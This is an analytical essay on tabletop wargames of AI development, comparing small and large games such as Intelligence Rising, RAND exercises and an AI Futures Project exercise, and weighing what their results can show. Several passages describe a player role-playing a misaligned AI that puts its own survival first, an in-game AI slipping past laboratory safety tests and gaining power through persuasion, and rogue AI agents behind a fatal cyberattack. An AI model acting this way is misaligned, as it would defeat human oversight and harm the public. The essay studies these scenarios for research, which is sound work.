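# Small and large wargames of AI development: what they can show, and when more actors change the result

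## How strategic games of AI development are played

In a wargame, people make decisions for parties in conflict or competition, and those decisions shape what happens next. Wargames developed in Prussia in the late eighteenth century as a way to teach military strategy, and businesses, medical schools and governments have since adapted them. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) uses the word for any reality-based game of decision-making, from a small seminar to an event of several days with many teams. In a tabletop exercise, the discussion-based form, players hear about a situation and say what they would do. Since 2017, researchers have used such exercises to play out the arrival of very powerful AI, with players deciding for the governments and companies that might build it or try to control it.

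In one of these games, held in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the game's world in 2035. Unemployment stood at 17.1 per cent, but most people were content because of social services such as a universal basic income. Sources had confirmed to the New York Times that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can) existed, and their confidence in its safety ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. China was preparing a small city on Mars.

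Any conclusions about real presidents or AI depend partly on who made which decisions in the game. The three players chose policies for three governments. The facilitator, who ran the game, determined how the technology advanced and what the players' actions led to. Nobody played an AI company. The facilitator was therefore at least as responsible as the presidents for AGI arriving by 2035, but the players themselves decided on any bargains between the presidents.

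Most of the published detail on such games comes from one family of games. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person AI role-play at Oxford in 2017. It "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. He and his colleagues developed the idea into their own game, Intelligence Rising, which they have run for students, companies and AI researchers.

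### One turn, step by step

A player needs a role before play begins. In the early Cambridge games, the facilitator sometimes spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player, discussing the strategic questions that interested them and filling out the character. At other times the facilitator announced the available roles and left the background reading to the players. Avin and colleagues told players to work towards a world their character would want, within real-world constraints. They also warned against too much caution, saying that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality.

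Each turn represented one or two years, and a game lasted four to eight turns. Players negotiated early in the turn and acted afterwards, with some actions public and some private, so their agreements were not binding. For example, if the Chinese player agreed to an American proposal for a joint limit on military AI, China could still announce the limit publicly while privately funding a military laboratory.

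In Intelligence Rising, all teams commit to their actions each turn without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the actions at once (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*). So the Chinese player must decide whether to honour the limit before learning whether the American player has done so.

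The next step is adjudication, which means deciding the result of each action, such as whether the secret laboratory succeeds and whether American intelligence notices it. In the early games the facilitator decided by judgement, sometimes with the help of a random number generator. Larger wargames may give the task to a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate, especially where players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. The adjudicator also has to add events that no player intended. Hogan and Brennen mention civil disturbance and terrorism, which can be central to the outcome of a political crisis.

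The facilitator then describes the new state of the world. The facilitator may report the results of private actions only to the team that took them, so in this example the American player could start the next turn still believing in the agreement.

A debrief follows the last turn. The facilitator reveals whatever remained hidden, and the players judge how well they met their characters' goals. They also say which developments surprised them and where they disagree with how someone chose or resolved an action. Avin and colleagues regard this step as crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. The debrief leaves a lasting record only if someone writes it down, and facilitators had completed 17 documentation forms for the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed.

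Some exercises leave out several of these steps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour exercises at RAND, an American research institute, with no opposing team. In the four reported runs, all the participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor. An expert briefed the group on a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The group discussed aims and options and recommended a course of action. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. RAND's researchers had written that development beforehand, so nothing the committee recommended in the first turn could change who was responsible. Such an exercise can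 show what officials would want to know in a crisis, but it has no adversary who responds to their decisions.

### Freeform and structured games

In a freeform game, players may attempt anything plausible and the facilitator judges the result. In a structured game, players have set actions and resources, and rules determine most results. Hogan and Brennen call these two types "qualitative" and "quantitative". They see the clearest example of the contrast at RAND in the 1950s, where the Mathematical Analytics Division and the Social Sciences Division produced rival versions of a "Cold War Game".

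Intelligence Rising began as a freeform game. The variety of scenarios was welcome, but they had so little in common that Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns across them. Fixed roles and rules made the sessions more consistent. According to CSER, they also allowed more kinds of participants to take a full part and reduced the expertise the facilitator needed.

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for Intelligence Rising players, lays out the later rules. Each team takes two actions a round, at least one of them public, and draws on four resources: hard power (military force), soft power, cyber power and budget. It also assigns its AI researchers, called "talent", to new technologies or products. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn,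 or if it safely develops a transformative technology. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a transformative technology arrives without sufficient safety measures.

The dice rules make it easy to calculate a researcher's value. In the 2020 version, a project received one die for each unit of talent, each with a one-in-three chance of success. If one success is enough, a project with three units succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)³, about 70 per cent. A rival who poaches two of those units cuts the chance to 33 per cent. Players in such a game compete for talent partly because of the dice rules the designers chose.

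Even so, the rules of Intelligence Rising cover research closely but leave policy actions open-ended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators still had to use significant judgement on the spot, including on major questions such as what happens when a government tries to nationalise a company and how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be. Different facilitators handled these questions somewhat differently.

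It is hard to establish whether a game's format changes its outcome, because designers usually alter several features together. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, with language models as the players. In two tests with freeform moves and no assigned goals, the models avoided war. In a third, the experimenters gave one state the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms, and nuclear use followed. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of its simulations, but it had both a menu of moves and specified goals, and the experimenters do not know which difference mattered. They ran each test only a few times, and people may not behave as the models did. The result is still a reason for care in comparing early and late versions of Intelligence Rising, because the game gained victory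 conditions as well as rules for research.

### People, actors and stakeholders

The size of a game can be measured by the number of people in the room, the number of actors they play, or the number of stakeholders. An actor is any government, company, AI system or group whose decisions the game represents. Stakeholders are all the real-world parties that affect AI development or are affected by it, so they outnumber both the actors and the people in the room.

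The eight-player version of Intelligence Rising, for example, has only four organisations. The US team consists of the president and the secretary of defense, and the Chinese team consists of the president and the minister of national defense. The technology companies Alphabet and Tencent each have a chief executive and a head of their AI laboratory. Avin and colleagues observe that the list of identified stakeholders in the real world keeps growing, and they name militaries, NGOs, artists, environmentalists, criminals and citizens alongside governments and corporations. They call it an open research question which of these will matter, and add that power among them is unequal.

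A wargame can have more participants without having more actors. The four RAND runs had between 11 and 14 participants but only one actor, the US government. Extra participants bring knowledge and disagreement to an actor's decisions, but they don't represent another party. Organisers of Intelligence Rising can add people to existing teams or add another team. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game typically has four teams, and that a larger group can add Google or another technology company. Actors can be hard to count because people in one team can have separate interests. Avin and colleagues saw stable alliances form between the heads of AI laboratories in rival companies, which made each laboratory head something like a separate actor.

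The number of actors determines how much negotiation a game must allow for. With n actors, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs who could make a deal: three pairs for the three presidents, six for four organisations and 78 for thirteen factions. Adding a fifth person to the American team does not change the number of pairs.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues mention more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of different people. Those people never all played in one game, so the total doesn't show how many actors took part in a single run (one complete playing of the game).

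### Four ways to treat a stakeholder

A designer can assign a player to a stakeholder, have the facilitator play it, reduce it to a background variable or leave it out. Designers of different games often make different choices for the same stakeholder.

A player can bargain, refuse, lie and come up with a plan that nobody else expected. The AI Futures Project assigns players to a wider range of actors than Intelligence Rising does. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with about a dozen people, one of whom represented the whole AI safety ecosystem. Adler played the AI. Dice determined its initial values, which required him to choose the AI's survival over what was right for humanity when the two conflicted. In Intelligence Rising, AI is a technology that the teams develop, and no one plays it.

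The Endgame, a game for about 40 players designed by the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, originally included the EU. Phoenix removed it after its players apparently had little to do, according to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a post by a game designer who attended a trial in Berkeley. The players' idleness may reflect Europe's real position, but it may equally reflect a game that offered Europe none of the decisions it would face in reality, and the idleness alone is not enough to show which.

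The facilitator can instead run the stakeholder as a non-player actor. The same post suggests this for TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, whose aims (build chips, perhaps expand abroad, survive a Chinese attack) seemed too narrow to interest a player. A non-player actor can still respond to events, but the facilitator has limited time to decide both what it wants and whether it gets it. One participant in The Endgame, who had also played the AI Futures exercise, complained in a comment on the post that both games relied on quick, improvised rulings.

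A background variable is simpler still. The 2020 version of Intelligence Rising used a number called "world chaos" to represent global instability, including harmful side effects of AI such as the risk that excitement about AI would distract states from inequality or climate change. Citizens who lose their jobs can make this number worse, but they cannot offer to accept automation in return for a pension because no player negotiates for them. The Endgame instead had three players represent "The Public". They complained for two rounds and then attempted a coup against the US government. The game left the outcome of the coup unresolved.

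A stakeholder left out of a game plays no part unless someone thinks of it during play. This does happen in the looser games, where Avin and colleagues saw players create new organisations that the rules had not foreseen. In an exercise with a written scenario, a party can be prominent even though no player makes its decisions. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games describes a Chinese influence campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players respond as US policymakers, and the scenario sets China's choices.

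### The size of existing games

| Exercise | People in a run | Actors with players | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early unstructured Cambridge games | 3–70 | Varied; players often chose their roles | 4–8 turns | Avin and colleagues |
| Intelligence Rising, eight-player design | 8 | 4 organisations | 4–6 rounds of about 30 minutes | Avin and colleagues; *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* |
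| Intelligence Rising, 2020–2024 | Usually 8–12; 20–60 at conferences | 4 or more | 4–5 hours | Gruetzemacher and colleagues; Axios |
| AI Futures Project exercise | About 12 | Several, including the US government, the safety ecosystem and the AI | 30-minute rounds; over 6 hours | Adler; *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* |
| The Endgame | About 40 | Many factions, typically of 3 people | 3 rounds; about 1.5 hours | *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* |
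| RAND Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 11–14 | 1 | 2 turns; 2 hours | Smith and colleagues |

Games with more players do not always run longer. The Endgame had 40 players and lasted about an hour and a half, while the AI Futures exercise had a dozen and lasted about six hours. The participant who had tried both guessed that the shorter game was about as instructive. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that the number of players is a poor guide to how much people learn from a game.

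Organisers can repeat short sessions, which is an advantage for research. RAND designed its format to need no preparation from participants, and its *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control draws on 26 games, played across five scenarios from June 2025 to February 2026. Full-scale wargames are much harder to repeat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe events that can last more than a week, take from months to over a year to plan, and often need many adjudicators, facilitators and note-takers. The Endgame had enough players for a full-scale wargame, but no resource rules limited its factions, and a single game master decided what they could do.

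## What happens in small games with few rules

In a game with few rules, a list of the moves explains little unless the players also say what they knew and what they were trying to achieve. Players of two small games of AI development have written down both. In one game, a person played a rogue AI. The other produced an agreement to stop most AI research and ended with an American nuclear attack on China.

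### Playing a rogue AI

The first account comes from Adler, an AI researcher who took part in an AI Futures Project exercise and wrote about it in June 2025. The exercise starts from the forecast in *AI 2027*, in which AI systems become better at AI research than the best human researchers, help build their own successors and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. The forecast has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity, depending on the choices of groups such as the American and Chinese governments. The exercise keeps the forecast's pace of AI progress unless the players change it, and it lets them look for other endings. In a variant called "Plan A", for example, the humans won by pausing AI development.

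The players sat around a conference table, with those playing the US president and the president's chief of staff opposite Adler. The players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security to pursue their characters' goals. Each round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training stronger AI systems.

The dice roll that set the AI's values reflects the organisers' belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so the first powerful AI might share human values by luck or might pursue something else. A different roll would have given the same dozen people a different game. One run can't show how likely a rogue AI is, because the organisers chose the odds when they decided what each roll would mean. It can show how a group of people might respond to an AI that puts its own survival first.

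Adler played an AI that grew more capable every round while his own ability stayed the same, and he points out that his plans were probably worse than anything a real superintelligence would devise. If a human player finds a way past the other players, a more capable AI could presumably find it too, as long as the facilitator judged the humans' defences correctly, but a more capable AI might also succeed where the human player fails. A facilitator can compensate for the player's limits by letting more of the AI's moves work, but then the AI's strength in the game depends on the facilitator's estimate.

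No human player can produce superhuman arguments, so someone has to decide how well an AI's arguments work in the game. After a run known as "Optimal China", one participant concluded that AI systems could effectively take over by persuasion quite early in the game, once they were advising everyone who mattered, but was unsure whether real AI systems would be so persuasive. In the same run, the American laboratories missed the AI's desire for power because their safety tests mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway. That finding depends much less on how clever the AI player was, and safety researchers could check it against the tests that real laboratories use.

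In the title of his account, Adler credits the simulation with changing how he thought about AI risk. He says it helped him learn what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A researcher who has spent an afternoon planning from the AI's side may well notice weaknesses that are hard to see from the human side. The game doesn't show whether a real AI would want to exploit them, because dice determined Adler's motive.

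### The Singapore Agreement

In the second game, five people played Intelligence Rising online. Two played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The players came from AI Safety Camp, a programme for people working together on AI safety research. The game probably took place in about the first half of 2021, because *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp*, a summary from June that year, lists Alphabet's player in one of the camp's six teams. The facilitator was one of the three whose experience Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe.

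The American players first suggested a pledge to publish all research on AI safety. Over six years of game time, this grew into the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where the players negotiated. Under the agreement, the United States would stop Alphabet from developing new AI capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and safety research would be public. The Americans thought this would stop the race, but at the end of the turn they realised that companies run by the facilitator, such as Sony and OpenAI, would carry on. Tencent and Alphabet spent soft power to get those companies to stop, but some continued, and Alphabet's player began to worry that one of them would build transformative AI first.

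China had been secretly investing in cyber power since the first round. Its dice rolls failed in the first two rounds, but the investment was large enough to bring recurring benefits, and China built a lead that could win it the game under the three-point rule. In public, China presented itself as a responsible power and asked the United States and Alphabet to share their technology. It also provoked a naval clash near Taiwan in which each side sank a ship, but backed down when the facilitator ruled out further AI negotiations for that round.

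The Americans now considered breaking their own agreement. A new capability could prevent China from winning, but Alphabet could research it only if the US government ignored the work. One American player recalled agreeing to ignore only work on autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet's player saw an opportunity to go further. Alphabet had the most AI researchers and had done the most safety research, so the player reasoned that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet. The company openly researched human-level decision-making, which was a step towards AGI.

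China attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California and used its cyber power to damage the company's servers and block an American military response. The United States offered to submit to Chinese rule, but the facilitator judged this very unlikely to succeed under the populist president then in office, and the dice roll failed. The United States then backed Alphabet's attempt to complete AGI, but the Chinese attack had left the company with only one unit of researchers, and the attempt failed. The United States also used strategic nuclear weapons against Chinese technology companies and cyber forces. China's coalition survived because its cyber power was spread over many places, and it won the game. China then spent years testing a set of advanced AI services before deploying them safely.

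### Acting as a government or as oneself

*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the players' slides for Intelligence Rising, tells people to act as their character might. One of the American players found this difficult and kept switching between predicting what a Kamala Harris administration would do and acting as an altruist who had got into government. The player supported cooperation early on out of personal preference, although nothing in the rules rewarded it. The Singapore Agreement is therefore poor evidence that a real American government would propose such a deal. How the deal broke down may be more informative, because by then the players had rivals to worry about and something to lose.

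China's player had expected the others to behave like this, predicting that people from AI Safety Camp would be "nerdy and kind" and would want a happy ending even when playing politicians who did not care about one. The player asked to play China in order to outmanoeuvre them, partly to teach people in AI safety to be careful around ruthless partners, and admitted to enjoying the chance to be rebellious and competitive. Even China, the most hard-headed actor in the game, was therefore following one person's private plan.

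China's player thought the result roughly matched how Chinese officials have behaved abroad, but saw a flaw in it, because real Chinese politicians probably care more about keeping their positions at home than China's leaders did in the game. Nobody played a rival within the Chinese leadership, so the player had no position to defend and could devote every move to foreign policy.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found similar difficulties in other runs. Even American participants were not good at switching quickly from a president of one party to a president of the other. The American players in the Singapore Agreement game had to do this when Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, won the presidential election. The facilitators saw players become more confident in their roles over the four years of the study. But they recruited mostly by word of mouth, and the players tended to come from groups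 already interested in AI strategy and risk. Of the 43 runs, 21 took place in Britain, eight were fully remote and none of the rest was in China, so a person playing the Chinese president will often be guessing how that president would act.

Adler had less reason to be confused about his role, because he knew from the dice what his character valued most. But nobody can check his performance against the behaviour of a real superintelligence, whereas a former official can at least tell the person playing the president that no president would do that.

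### Experience and a missing clause

China's player had played the game at the previous year's camp and knew which early investments would pay off. The player immediately contacted Tencent's player to arrange a partnership, and later called the advantage of this experience a little unfair. According to the slides, teams have ten minutes in the first round to get into character, form a strategy and choose their actions. Newcomers also have to learn the rules in that time.

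Inexperience probably changed the course of the game. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the forbidden research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked. The player also thought the research alone would produce transformative AI, but it took another step. By the time the player had assigned Alphabet's researchers, it was too late to make the project secret, so the war started with a public violation of the agreement. The facilitator thought that a real Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the work, and that breaking the agreement openly was less realistic.

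Keeping the project secret might not have prevented the war. China had a large lead in cyber power and might have discovered the project a turn later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of AI models and algorithmic secrets among the most common events in their games. But by then Alphabet might have completed AGI, so the player's misunderstanding could have decided who won.

A second mistake was in the text of the agreement. The American player's first draft had a clause requiring China to sign a promise not to hack others and to give up one point of cyber power. After talks with Alphabet, China's player hurriedly posted an amended version without that clause. The American player had to sign immediately to complete the agreement that round and did not notice. One point could matter because a lead of three wins the game. The clause would also have let other countries accuse China of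 breaking its word when it kept building up its cyber forces. China's player called the episode both sneaky and an oversight, so it is unclear how deliberate it was.

Governments have lawyers who compare drafts, so they would be unlikely to lose a clause on hacking this way. The omission happened mostly because the game was rushed and one person had to negotiate, read and sign. It still fits a broader pattern that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, in which deception is common and trust remains difficult even after the actors have agreed to slow down. Real governments can deceive each other too, but they would have to use methods that a careful reading would not expose, such as ambiguous wording or secret programmes.

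### Two minutes of confusion

When Alphabet announced its research, the American team had already used both of its actions for the turn. One of the players had about two minutes to respond and, by their own account, spent them in frustration. The player only later thought of declaring that the US military would seize Alphabet and leaving the facilitator to decide whether the rules allowed it. The other players were appalled that the United States had betrayed the agreement it had championed, and China attacked.

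The player came away with a vivid sense that a few minutes like these might one day destroy everyone. That lesson is doubtful because minutes of play represent much longer periods. If a 30-minute round covers one or two years, as in the early Cambridge games, two minutes represent three and a half to seven weeks. A real president with several weeks could call in Alphabet's executives, go to court or send in federal agents. In Adler's exercise, where a round of the same length covered perhaps three months, two minutes would represent about six days.

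The limit of two actions has a similar effect. The designers added it to make teams ration their attention, and real leaders do neglect some problems while they deal with others. But a president who has launched two policies this year can still respond to an emergency. Playing the game again with one emergency response allowed per team would show how much of the disaster came from the limit.

Governments could still run short of time. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six RAND exercises from 2025 in which American participants faced a new Chinese AI system and a wave of cyberattacks. The participants repeatedly asked for governments to prepare plans in advance so that officials would not have to improvise under extreme pressure. The American player's panic is a plausible human reaction to surprise, even though the two-minute deadline came from the game.

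The facilitator was also under pressure. Alphabet's move was a surprise, and the facilitator later said that dice should have decided whether the company could keep its work secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to keep track of the game world online, where players talked in parallel video chats and sent private messages, but they thought this did not directly affect the stories that emerged. In this game, however, a facilitator with more time might have let Alphabet attempt its research in secret, and China would then have had no public violation to punish.

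### One winner or none

Under the rules, one actor could win or all of them could lose, but they could not all win. Suppose a player values winning at 1, a loss for everyone at 0 and a rival's victory at *v*. The player can concede, which is worth *v*, or take a gamble that wins with probability *p* and otherwise destroys everyone, which is worth *p*. The gamble is better when *p* is greater than *v*. If *v* is 0.8, the gamble must have more than an 80 per cent chance of success. If *v* is 0, because the player sees a rival's victory as no better than everyone's destruction, any chance of success is enough.

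The American player reached much the same conclusion during the game. The player realised that someone who cared enough about the world's survival would hardly mind who won, but decided not to act on this so that the game would stay fun and competitive. Afterwards the player wished they had demanded much more for breaking the agreement, and asked for a version in which everyone could win together. This is unusually direct evidence that the wish for a good game affected a decision, because the player knowingly set aside the better choice.

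The rule that only one actor can win has some basis in reality. A real government might regard a rival's permanent dominance as almost as bad as a catastrophe, and would then have a low *v* even without the rule. But real governments can also look for arrangements in which nobody dominates. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to believe that a good outcome often requires states with opposing ideologies to guarantee each other's autonomy. They also saw teams reach the most advanced AI at the same time, so that several actors held power at the end, and the victory rule therefore evidently does not force every game towards a single winner.

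Measuring how strong the effect is would take repeated games. The nuclear use in the War on the Rocks tests also followed an explicit goal, but that comparison had only a few runs. Nobody has reported a replay of the Singapore Agreement game with a shared victory. Organisers could give half the groups the existing rule and the other half a cooperative one, then compare how many agreements survived in each half.

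### Who had influence, and what they knew

The attack on Alphabet was partly the facilitator's idea. China's player had seriously considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator, who would also judge the result, mentioned in a private conversation that other countries would condone the use of military force. In a game with fixed moves, the player would have read the available attacks and their consequences in advance.

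Researchers take the possibility of such attacks seriously. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress. In the earlier RAND exercises on a cyber surprise, many participants, some of them former senior national security officials, wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. The inclination to strike first therefore also appears outside AI Safety Camp and in games without a victory rule, although those officials faced no opposing team that could strike back.

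Players in the two games had very different information. RAND's players did not know how capable the Chinese system was, or whether the attacks came from Beijing, an AI beyond its operators' control or someone else. In the Singapore Agreement game, everyone could see what Alphabet was researching and what it might lead to. China's player doubted that real political leaders would find it so obvious that a company was building an AI that would take over the world. Such doubt could delay an attack on a real company, or provoke one against a company that was not close to AGI, a mistake the players had little opportunity to make.

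The speed of the attack shocked Alphabet's player, because neither China nor the United States had punished similar research by the companies that the facilitator ran. Alphabet had the largest pool of AI researchers, which may explain some of the difference. It also had a player on the call, who had made a promise and broken it. The other companies had no player to accuse or bargain with, and the players may have come to treat their research as background to the game.

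China's player complained more broadly that a few central individuals had too much influence and too clear an idea of what their actions would achieve. The player thought this was hard to avoid in a role-playing game. One person could commit China to a treaty, redirect its cyber forces and attack California without persuading a general or a party committee. American institutions sometimes got in the way, as when Congress failed to pass a bill to join China's coalition, but only when the facilitator brought them in. The rest of the world also affected the game only when the facilitator brought it in. The United States came close to collapse, which China's player would have expected to cause a global recession, but the facilitator assumed that other countries were relatively unaffected.

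## The case that small games give credible insight

The main argument for small games is that it often takes another person, with different aims, to find a gap in a plan. In the Singapore Agreement game, one of the American players remembered allowing Alphabet to work on autonomous cyber weapons. Alphabet's player used that permission to take a step towards AGI. The Americans might have gone over their plan for much longer without seeing the danger, because they were looking at it from the government's side.

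### Schelling's argument from surprise

Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, argued in a 1987 essay that war games can give one kind of insight that ordinary analysis cannot. *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes the essay at length. Schelling also valued the more familiar advantages of games. For example, people memorise the streets of Berlin faster in a game than from a map, and officials can mock their own government's policies while in character. He saw no reason why ordinary analysis could not, in principle, produce the same insights. But he wrote that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

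Suppose a planner lists the ways a rival might respond to a treaty and prepares for each one. More thought makes the list longer, but the planner cannot check whether it is complete, because any missing responses are ones the planner has not thought of. A second person with different goals and knowledge would write a different list. In a game, that person chooses the rival's response, and the planner has to deal with it even if it was not on the planner's list.

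Schelling had defended games earlier, in a 1964 exchange with Robert Levine and William Jones at RAND. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). In it, Schelling defined a game as having at least two separate centres of decision, none of which knows everything the others are planning. He compared this situation to a drawing with a hidden face. The artist knows where the face is and must show the drawing to someone else to learn how hard it is to find. Similarly, a government that sends a rival a warning already knows what the warning means, so it cannot easily tell how clear it is to the rival.

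By this definition, the Cambridge game with three presidents is a game, but the exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series are not, because they have no opposing team. Schelling's argument requires only two sides, so it supports small games as well as large ones.

We cannot tell from this argument how many of the important surprises a game will find. The Hoover Institution recounts a famous success, the games in which the US Naval War College worked out how to fight Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz later remarked that nothing in the Pacific war had surprised him except kamikaze tactics. This is a commander's recollection after a victory, so it may overstate what the games anticipated. The exception also matters, because American officers played the Japanese side, and a tactic that none of them thought of could not appear in their games. A dozen people from the same circle of AI researchers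 may likewise all overlook the same possibilities.

Games can also produce results that their organisers did not expect. A participant in early Cold War crisis games told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected it to be easy to create situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The first game he joined was meant to study events at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, but in many games, nothing much ever happened there. If the organisers had written a scenario instead, they would presumably have included the escalation they expected.

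### When role-play suits a problem

Avin and colleagues list five conditions under which role-play suits a problem. Three come from a 1996 chapter by Edward Parson: important outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents, the available choices are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The other two come from J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher: large changes are expected, and the decision-makers are in conflict.

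AI development meets the first condition when the question is political, such as whether a treaty will hold or who will control the technology. Whether an advanced AI system is safe also depends on technical facts that negotiation cannot change. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll at the end usually decides whether the system is safe, even after the players have agreed to wait until they are very confident that it is. Players may therefore learn something about races and treaties from the game, but they cannot learn from it how difficult it is to make AI safe.

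The second condition fits very well, because nobody has a full list of what a government could do about a company that is close to building AGI. It therefore makes sense to let players propose actions freely, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players on government teams often struggled to invent effective regulation.

Many governments, AI laboratories and chipmakers may have to work together, so AI development also meets Parson's third condition. But a small game includes only a few of these organisations, and two or three people play each one, so it represents even those poorly. Players sitting side by side as president and defence secretary can agree in a minute on something that would take real departments months.

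Avin and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AI will transform society. They made AI progress fast in their game, partly because nobody can role-play the politics of 2100 realistically. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later wrote that the game's pace, which was faster than the designers' own median estimates, had turned out to be surprisingly accurate. If AI instead changed society slowly, analysts could learn a good deal by extrapolating from the past and would need a game less.

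The decision-makers have plenty of conflict, though it may not be the kind best suited to prediction. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, considers that role playing predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. Cold War crises came close to this, because the superpowers mattered so much more than other states that the staff running a game could decide what the others did. The standard version of Intelligence Rising has four organisations, and the American companies are in conflict with the US government as well as with China. It comes closer to the conditions Armstrong describes when each company sides with its own government.

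Armstrong adds that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. In at least 10 of the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, more than half the participants worked in AI development or governance. Such people can probably play the head of an AI laboratory well, but they have less in common with a president and even less with a Chinese defence minister.

AI development is a reasonable subject for role-play, and a small game does not cost much to try. A RAND memorandum on three kinds of crisis game describes their cost as moderate compared with other research techniques. It is harder to decide what conclusions a game's results justify.

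### Five kinds of claim

People use games to support claims that differ greatly in how much evidence they need. The examples here all concern conflict over AI.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | A company uses a government's exception to break an international agreement | One run in which each step withstands criticism from experts |
| A mechanism works in a certain way | A state that is falling behind attacks because it fears permanent domination | The players' reasons, recorded at the time, and ideally a replay without the suspected cause |
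| A pattern recurs | States that are falling behind often attack | Many runs with different players and facilitators, and a fixed definition of an attack |
| An outcome has a certain frequency | Such states attack in 40 per cent of races | A count over a representative set of runs, and evidence that the game's frequencies match real ones |
| An event will happen | China will attack an American laboratory | A record of successful forecasts by the same method |

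A single run is enough to show that something is possible, as long as the facilitator's rulings were realistic. In the Singapore Agreement game, China's attack on California succeeded partly because the facilitator thought other countries would condone it, so a critic who rejects that judgement can dismiss the attack as unrealistic. Alphabet's abuse of the American exception is better evidence because it required only a vague permission and a company with its own ambitions, both of which exist outside the game.

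A single run can also support a claim about a mechanism, because the players can explain why they acted. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, repeats an example from a war college where students replayed the ancient war between Athens and Sparta. Four of the five Athenian teams attacked Syracuse, although they all knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. Each team explained that Persia threatened Athens's supply of wheat from the Black Sea and that there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse. The students found a sensible motive for a decision that their instructor had regarded as a plain mistake, though they did not prove that the real Athenians had reasoned this way.

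But players can be wrong about their own reasons, and several possible causes occur together in a single run. The usual remedy is to play again with one thing changed. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes RAND games designed for this purpose. The researchers had a system for recording play and could change variables before rerunning the game. The LessWrong post quotes an account of military games that apply the same logic by having one group fight with current weapons and another with new ones. A single small game can suggest a mechanism and give one example of it, but it cannot show what happens when the suspected cause is removed.

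Any claim that a pattern recurs needs repeated games. The US government played a series of games about Vietnam in the 1960s, and an article in War on the Rocks describes their findings as remarkably consistent despite changes in players, circumstances and design. In the first, played in 1962, the team opposing the United States said it intended to win even if it took years. The players concluded that American troops, once sent, would stay for some time. One game could have reflected the views of one stubborn player, but that explanation becomes less likely as new players reach the same result. People remember these games partly because they turned out to be right, and a consistently wrong series would be less famous.

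Claims about frequencies and future events need still more evidence. If war breaks out in one run of a game, it could still be rare or almost certain across many runs. The best-known evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from Armstrong, who told Knowledge at Wharton that role-players were right 61 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for unaided judgement, but he used 352 students and five situations to show this.

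Parson thought games unsuitable for most experimental purposes because researchers cannot easily repeat them under controlled conditions, according to *Parson* (2007), a blog post about his chapter. Levine worried in 1964 that many readers would take a game's result for a confirmed conclusion if the write-up made it sound like one.

### The study of 43 games

In the largest published study of games about AI races (*Futures*, 2025), Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to find patterns that recur across games instead of relying on single runs. The study covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

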